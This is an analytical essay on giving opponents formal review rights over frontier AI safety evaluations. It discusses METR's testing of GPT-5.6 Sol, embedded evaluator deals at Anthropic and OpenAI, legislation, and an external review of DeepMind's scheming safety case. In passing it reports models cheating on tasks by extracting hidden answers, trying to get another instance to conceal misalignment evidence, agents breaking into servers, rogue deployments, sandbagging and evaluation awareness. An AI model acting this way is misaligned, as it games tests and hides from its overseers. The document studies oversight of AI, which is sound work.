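# Giving opponents review rights over AI evaluations

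## What would it mean to give an opponent review rights over an AI evaluation?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system at or close to the limit of what current AI can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best. Frontier safety evaluations test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-protected computer networks or doing AI research without people. They also test whether the safeguards around the model hold. The company that built the model usually designs the evaluation, or else invites an outside organisation, called a third-party evaluator, to do so.

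Adversarial review would give an adverse party, meaning a person or body whose interests or stated views oppose the developer's, some formal power over the evaluation protocol. This power is called a review right, and it can be as weak as a letter announcing the test or as strong as a veto. The protocol is the written plan of the test. It states the claim at issue, the tasks, how testers prompt and equip the model, how they score it, what result counts as dangerous, and what they will publish. To hold a review right, the adverse party needs standing, which is a recognised place in the procedure that the developer cannot withdraw when the criticism becomes unwelcome.

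These tests inform decisions about training and releasing AI models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, their safety frameworks typically include two stages. The developer first checks whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold must also have safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight.

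A test result can matter long before any customer sees the model. In September 2026, OpenAI put a model at the Critical level for the first time. It announced in *Path to Astra* that the model, Astra, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if given the right tools and access. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was sorting its safeguards into those for research, internal use and public release.

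### Where a choice can change the result

In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had not yet released. The test is useful to examine because METR was open about how much the result depended on its own choices.

An opponent could first dispute which threat to test. METR wanted to know whether the model could automate AI research, the concern behind OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement. It focused more on what the model can do than on what it is inclined to do, reasoning that capability is for now the tighter limit on a catastrophic loss of control. A critic could disagree, since the model cheated on tasks and the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Someone who worried mainly about sabotage would have started with that behavior and run a different test.

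Then the tasks. METR's measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. For most of them METR hires skilled people to do the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as its length, t. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's results, which can be written as

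P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln t)),

where a and b are constants that METR estimates for each model. The curve crosses 50% where ln t = a/b. An 80% horizon is shorter, at ln t = (a − ln 4)/b, so even the reliability level is a choice.

Critics can argue that METR's time horizons are too high or too low. METR itself found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a grader judges the work as a whole, which suggests that tidy tasks overstate what the models can do. A pseudonymous outside analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, so this objection applies to the level of the horizons and hardly at all to the trend. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the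 estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the straight-line relation between difficulty and ln t. In his recalculation, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. METR uses a small set of practice tasks to pick a scaffold, the software that lets the model act step by step. It then launches six runs per task under limits on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Developers' safety policies commonly promise full elicitation, as METR noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed in *More compute, more capability* that raising the cap on computing changes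 the measured capability. In one hacking exercise from that work, which takes a human expert about 20 hours, no tested model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure without learning that more tokens could change the result. On one of its own suites AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens, because without it the models succeed so often that a time horizon can't be calculated. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability as a function of the computing allowed, which seems right, though someone still has to decide which point on the curve to compare with a threshold.

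METR had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated, which METR defines as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It did this more often than any public model METR had run on the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts such runs as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) but leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data. Transformer, an AI news publication, pointed out that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the rival developer Anthropic, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

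All of these scoring rules are defensible, because a run that ends in a stolen answer doesn't show whether the model could have done the work. METR endorsed none of the three numbers, and its task suite stops giving reliable measurements at about 16 hours anyway. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of measurements. The rest of its title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure".

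METR nevertheless concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in capabilities. That reasoning may well have been sound, but an opponent would want to see the scores.

People with the same evidence can also disagree about whether a threshold has been met. Anthropic's policy sets one at AI progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that automation is a plausible cause. In the filing for its share sale, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra read a public METR report on the company and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in that investigation and did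 not see the unredacted report.

Reporting comes last. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR states that it changed no conclusion at their request, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The report that Cotra read, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was redacted before publication. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers often lack even basic context. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered various points. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for their access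 and resources, and 0.15 for who chose and paid them.

### A scale of review rights

An opponent could have a say in any of these choices, through rights that vary widely in strength. The rights below are listed from weakest to strongest, with invented examples.

| Right | What its holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn that a test will take place, and when | A developer tells a rival two weeks ahead that it will test a new model for self-improvement. |
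| Comment | Send criticisms, which the tester may ignore | The rival writes that the token cap is too low for day-long tasks. |
| Inspection of materials | Read the tasks, prompts, scoring code and data | A university critic reads the scoring code in a secure room. |
| Observation of the run | Watch the test and the scoring as they happen | The critic sits in while reviewers decide which runs count as cheating. |
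| Proposing tests | Add tasks that the tester must run | A campaign group adds ten tasks in which the model could tamper with its own monitoring. |
| Replication | Repeat the test on the same model | A second laboratory reruns the tasks with its own scaffold and publishes its own figure. |
| Objection with a ruling | Take a dispute to an adjudicator, a neutral person or panel whose decision binds both sides | A panel orders the developer to report the time horizon under all three cheating rules. |
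| Published dissent | Put a disagreement into the official report | The report carries the critic's statement that the model may have crossed the threshold. |
| Veto | Stop the use of a protocol or result, with no one able to overrule the refusal | The critic rejects the cheating rule, and the developer cannot rely on the test until the rule changes. |

The order is rough. A published dissent binds nobody, and a developer might prefer one to losing a ruling. It ranks higher because it lets the opponent take disputes to the public, even after the adjudicator has decided them.

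METR puts the analysis code and raw data for its time-horizon work online, so outsiders can recompute its figures without permission. But ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time, and could only ask METR for the data as a courtesy. A right of inspection would require METR to hand the data over or give a reason for refusing.

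The gap between comment and anything stronger is also wide in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for outside vetting of its protocols, because the developer sought external input only "as deemed appropriate". The assessment called for required input from named organisations, and for outsiders to validate the method rather than only supply information.

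### Red-teaming and independent audit

In adversarial review, an adverse party with review rights challenges the test plan. This is easy to confuse with red-teaming, which the Frontier Model Forum calls adversarial testing, where a team makes structured attempts to get around a model's safeguards and draw out harmful behaviour. If a red team spends two weeks trying to break a safeguard and fails, the developer has a reassuring result. The adverse party would then ask why the test lasted two weeks, how skilled the attackers were, and whether they had the version that the public will get.

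Independent auditors also examine the plan, but they are supposed to have no stake. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. They want auditors to be free from commercial or political influence, which by definition rules out an adverse party. The Frontier Model Forum's "methodology review" is similarly neutral. An outside assessor might check whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. The developer engages this assessor, whereas an opponent would ask the same question without being engaged by anyone. Embedded evaluators also work by agreement with the company, inside it and with access close to that of its staff. Four organisations now do this under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded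 assessments*.

Brundage and colleagues would give the audited company a structured chance to correct factual errors. Adversarial review would give an opponent a similar chance.

### Opponents in belief and opponents in interest

"Opponent" covers people with different reasons to object. A rival scientist who thinks a test understates or overstates the danger is an opponent in belief. A competitor who gains if the model ships late, or a litigant who wants damages, is an opponent in interest. One way to tell them apart is by how each would respond to a result they privately accepted as sound. The scientist would have a reason to change position, but the competitor would still lose sales to the model and so would have no reason to stop objecting.

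An opponent's motives will often be mixed. A rival developer may sincerely believe that a model is dangerous, and a scientist's reputation or grant may depend on the outcome of the dispute. The distinction between self-interest and sincere disagreement still matters when designing a procedure, because some arrangements, such as adversarial collaboration (in which opposing researchers design and run a study together), rely on both sides wanting to know the answer.

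The case for giving opponents review rights rests on motive. Staufer and colleagues note that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to game audits and to influence how the results read. Even an honest invited evaluator may stop looking once the answer seems plausible, while an opponent has a strong reason to keep looking. An opponent may also speak for people who now bear the risks of these systems but have little ability to contest the tests.

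The case against also rests on motive. Someone who wants to find flaws also has a reason to invent them, and a protocol contains so many debatable choices that an opponent can always find something to object to. An opponent who benefits from delay does not need to win the argument. Outsiders cannot easily tell the real flaws from the invented ones. A dispute over how to score cheating can look trivial even when it changes the result from 11 hours to 270. The practical question is therefore whether a procedure can get an opponent to reveal real flaws without raising too many invented ones, and how far up the scale of rights it has to go to do so. The experience of scientists, courts and commercial benchmarkers should be examined with that question in mind.

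## What rights do outside evaluators of frontier models have now?

Outside evaluators test frontier models before release with the developer's permission. During 2026 the best-placed evaluators gained more access and more freedom to publish. They still lack standing, because they can take part only as long as the developer consents, and none of them is an adverse party. The companies under test have held the strongest power on the scale, an outright veto over publication.

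### The pilot of early 2026

METR's terms with developers have changed quickly. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents that run inside a company without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

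Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning it writes before answering. Each also shared non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which non-public facts could be made public, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Under earlier arrangements, METR had to submit certain reports for approval.

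METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that some interesting supporting detail had been removed without any note to the reader.

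METR also chose to withhold some criticism. It said that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to resist. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

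Individually, these decisions look reasonable. A careful editor would cut a claim that the evidence can't support, and METR stands by its conclusions. But an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to require strong evidence before publishing criticism, and nobody outside can check how much METR required. An opponent would require less and publish some of the claims that METR dropped, though some of those would presumably be wrong.

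### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside frontier developers. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

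Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything that bears on safety. Some of the information could help malicious users, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. So the evaluators see the information and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants them to be expert and independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate.

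Anthropic chose METR as an evaluator and also works with two others, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It is in early talks with more, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, so Hugging Face would come close to being an adverse party if it evaluated OpenAI, but its talks are with Anthropic.

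The main change for METR is that Anthropic can no longer veto what it publishes, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), on the French technology site Clubic. Five days after the announcement, the old terms were still visible in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was written under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but even an unused veto can influence a text, because the writers know it exists.

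Under the new terms, Anthropic can still redact non-public information, and METR cannot overrule a redaction. METR did gain the right to tell readers when material has been redacted and whether any finding depends significantly on it. On the scale of review rights, METR therefore has inspection of materials and something close to published dissent. It soon used the second right in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which includes a partial disagreement with the company.

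### The redacted assessment

METR's first large assessment on these terms appeared on 5 November and examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work began before the October announcement and took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

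METR's central estimate was that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Growth in that score since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

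Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so it matters a good deal whether the right number is 1.4 or 1.9. Anyone arguing for either figure would need the key evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A second reader with different assumptions might well have reached a different view, which makes this a better case for adverse review than one where the data clearly supported a single conclusion.

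On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the complete METR safety report by 4 December, or else a reason for each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to give the committee the full report or the redacted parts. Pip White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. She added that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

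In a reply sent the same day under the same title (2026), Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material. He argued that it could still be shown to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on that basis by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to the worry that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

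Byrne seems to have the stronger argument. White's objection is about what rivals would learn, and they would learn nothing if a committee kept the report confidential. Anthropic could reply that committees sometimes leak, but White did not make that argument. Byrne has only asked so far. Commons committees can formally call for documents, though Parliament has few practical means of forcing a company to comply. The objection would be much stronger against a rival developer, which is also the opponent best equipped to check the analysis.

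### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's September pledge by also promising embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

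Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the most detail. Six people from Apollo, which specialises in testing AI for deceptive behaviour, will work within OpenAI for four months. They want to know whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control. They will examine whether training rewards this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether someone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

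According to Apollo Research, OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, though a company that wants to remove an embarrassing result may be able to find something confidential in it. Apollo could then at least describe the restriction, because it also negotiated what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

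Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal evaluations for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted). Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, will work onsite and judge how good those evaluations are and what they cover. This is closer to adversarial review than most outside testing is, because Transluce is examining OpenAI's tests as well as the models. It differs from adversarial review because OpenAI agreed to both the reviewer and the terms.

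The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and pointed out that OpenAI was acting voluntarily. But he argued that agreements with a limited scope fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary pledges by AI companies, and did not mention what Altman had said. Mowshowitz thought that omission looked like a retreat, though he hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access.

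The agreements are also short, at six weeks or four months, so if an evaluator's work becomes unwelcome, OpenAI can decline to sign another agreement rather than end the current one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on what its employees are willing to tell them. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

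Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also asked METR to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

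OpenAI gave Forlini a different account, saying it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the break-in. It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three researchers wrote in a joint letter that Balesni, whose work involved other companies, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

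OpenAI has not published the specific grounds, so an outsider cannot tell who is right. Companies need rules about confidential information, and safety staff can break them too. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR. METR is one of the four organisations that signed in November, so that has not happened.

The effect on remaining staff may not depend on who was right. Wang said the lesson for them was that people who work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". An employee who half believes this will be more careful in an interview with an evaluator. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on about fifteen such interviews, and a right to inspect documents probably would not make up for employees no longer volunteering information.

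### What the evaluators ask for

Two weeks before the dismissals, AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators, had published an open letter that addressed many of the same issues. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Markus Anderljung, who directs policy and research at the research group GovAI. The signatories, all of whom signed in a personal capacity, ask for five things.

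- Evaluators should be independent. AI companies should not own or govern them or be significant business partners, and no payment should depend on what they find.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different viewpoints, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and to speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions should be time-limited and restricted to critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
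- Companies should not retaliate over an unflattering conclusion, whether by suing or by causing an evaluator's funding to dry up.
- Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

The November agreements partly meet some of these conditions. OpenAI has embedded four organisations, and Apollo can describe its terms. The redaction rule in the signatories' letter is less demanding than it first appears, because it might have allowed Anthropic's cuts to METR's report, which Anthropic could plausibly defend as protecting a critical interest in intellectual property. But the rule would put a time limit on the redaction process, whereas White's letter gave no date on which the evidence will become public.

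Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. First, a dangerous model could do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, perhaps by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, the risk also depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it, and testing the model alone cannot assess those procedures. Third, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

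In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that evaluations center on the developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify and then report on publicly. Apollo warns that this may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. The procedure resembles adversarial review because an outsider tries to refute the developer's claims, and a real opponent could use it almost unchanged.

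However, none of these proposals includes a role for a real opponent. They are meant to make the evaluator neutral, well informed and hard to punish. The letter's request for differing viewpoints comes closest, but the company would still decide whose viewpoints to include. The signatories themselves say that embedded evaluation should supplement, not replace, wider access for independent researchers.

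### Is METR independent enough?

The most hostile criticism of these arrangements came from the blogger SE Gyges, before Anthropic had announced its terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges thought the comparison absurd, and answered no to the question in the title of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026).

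Gyges objects mainly to METR's personal closeness to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI lab staff. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would have to step aside.

METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, which developers sell. Gyges also traces a financial link between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR ten million dollars. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

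The third complaint is that METR has too few staff. It has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so Gyges doubts that METR could even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it.

Last, and least important to Gyges, METR can stay only as long as Anthropic wants it there, whereas a bank cannot opt out of its regulator.

This last point is the strongest of the four for the question of review rights. The financial argument has weakened somewhat, since METR reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. An organisation with that much money can survive losing a developer's goodwill, although it would still lose access. The staffing argument has held up better, since only the equivalent of two and a half people worked on an assessment that may bear on one of Anthropic's most important safety thresholds.

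The claim that METR's ties make it useless is harder to defend after November. METR published an estimate close to Anthropic's threshold and told readers that the company had removed most of the best evidence, which gave Byrne something to ask for. A captured evaluator would probably have done none of this. METR was willing to disagree, but it had no authority to act on the disagreement once Anthropic had made its redactions. This is roughly what Gyges predicted about authority, and it doesn't fit the argument about friendship.

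### What the law requires

Legal duties could give evaluators the authority that contracts do not, and the European Union comes closest to imposing such duties. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators, whom they appoint themselves, test models that pose systemic risk. They are exempt in some cases, such as when a model is as safe as one already assessed, or when they have searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one.

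The AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model and to appoint independent experts to do so. It also gives downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, a right to complain about breaches of the Act. Such a company may well compete with the developer, so this gives an adverse party limited standing. But it doesn't give the complainant a right to see a test or to get a decision on an objection to one.

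American state law requires less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and later amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both acts leave enforcement to the state, so a rival or an injured person cannot use them to contest an evaluation.

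The White House accord includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. The pledge leaves each company to pick its own. US federal testing also began with voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 to give a government institute early access to their models.

Britain's AI Security Institute is in a similar position. On 3 December, the minister Chris Elmore told the Commons that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment, and he credited its strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Three months earlier, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute, Ruberry reported for the news site Semafor (*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026).

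## What has outside criticism found in frontier safety evaluations?

Outside reviewers have found faults in developers' safety arguments and test plans, even though they had little power to require changes. In most cases, they showed that the evidence for a conclusion was weak, not that the conclusion was wrong. The most detailed published reviews concern Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

### DeepMind's scheming safety case

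In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. This meant they did not have to show that the model's goals were good, which is harder.

They reasoned that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and the other is situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of the setting it runs in. They then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. If H stands for the ability to cause severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, the argument runs:

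H → (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

therefore ¬H

The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own threat modelling, and the second with tests on tasks that stand in for real scheming.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed DeepMind's argument from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months, about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The main text of the review includes no rebuttal, though DeepMind could have made some good replies.

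The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it. Each read DeepMind's paper alone and noted concerns before the group discussed it. They traced ways a model used inside Google could do harm, such as by weakening safety systems that a later model could exploit. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, listed reasons why its steps might fail, and criticised the other's list.

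From this work, the team developed three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to support its conclusion. They argued first that DeepMind put too much weight on its tests of the model. Second, it relied too much on human oversight, since an AI system can produce more work than people can check and tired reviewers miss things. Third, they argued that DeepMind offered evidence only about the model, not about the company's own processes, while industries such as aviation and nuclear power require both.

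### Do the objections succeed?

DeepMind's paper never defines "severe harm". In other work, the company had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide what qualifies. The reviewers had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Their objection is sound because nobody can check whether a model is unable to cause severe harm unless they know what counts as severe harm. DeepMind could have prevented the objection by defining the term in a sentence or two.

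The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, which DeepMind used to argue that a model under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to do so. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind supported the claim with only a short paragraph of analogy, and they cited two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed bad code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

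Knight Capital is a poor example because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike is a better one, even though its outage was an accident and DeepMind's safety case was about deliberate sabotage, because ordinary checks that miss a harmful change made by mistake can miss the same change made on purpose. DeepMind's stronger objection would be that the outage did not significantly harm humanity. The outage is a counter-example under the reviewers' definition but may not be under DeepMind's, so the missing definition matters here too.

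Even if the example works, it only removes the need for stealth. The top line of the argument becomes H → A, and DeepMind could still reach its conclusion by relying on the awareness tests alone to show that Gemini lacked situational awareness.

The reviewers judged the tests by their likelihood ratio, meaning how much more likely the results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They published no numbers because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's own tasks, but weak support for the more important claim that Gemini lacked the stealth or awareness to do harm in real use. The awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the stealth tests were partly dependent on each other, so they provided less evidence than the same number of independent tests would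 have. DeepMind also left unclear whether the system it tested had the tools and memory that staff might give it.

DeepMind could fix each of those problems by changing its tests. It would find it much harder to answer the complaint that it had not proved the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A model that hides its abilities would undermine the results of almost any behavioural test, including this one, and it is hard to see what proof would satisfy the reviewers. The objection is a good reason to have less confidence in all such tests, but a weak reason to reject this one in particular. An opponent who only wanted to block a model could raise it every time.

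The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They held it to the standard for a deployment decision, so their complaints about missing hazard analysis are much weaker if it was only research. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. An email might have settled both points. The reviewers thought closer contact would have let them send the case back early and ask for what was missing. Their paper appeared ten months after the June 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

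### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had much better access to Anthropic. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of the company's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

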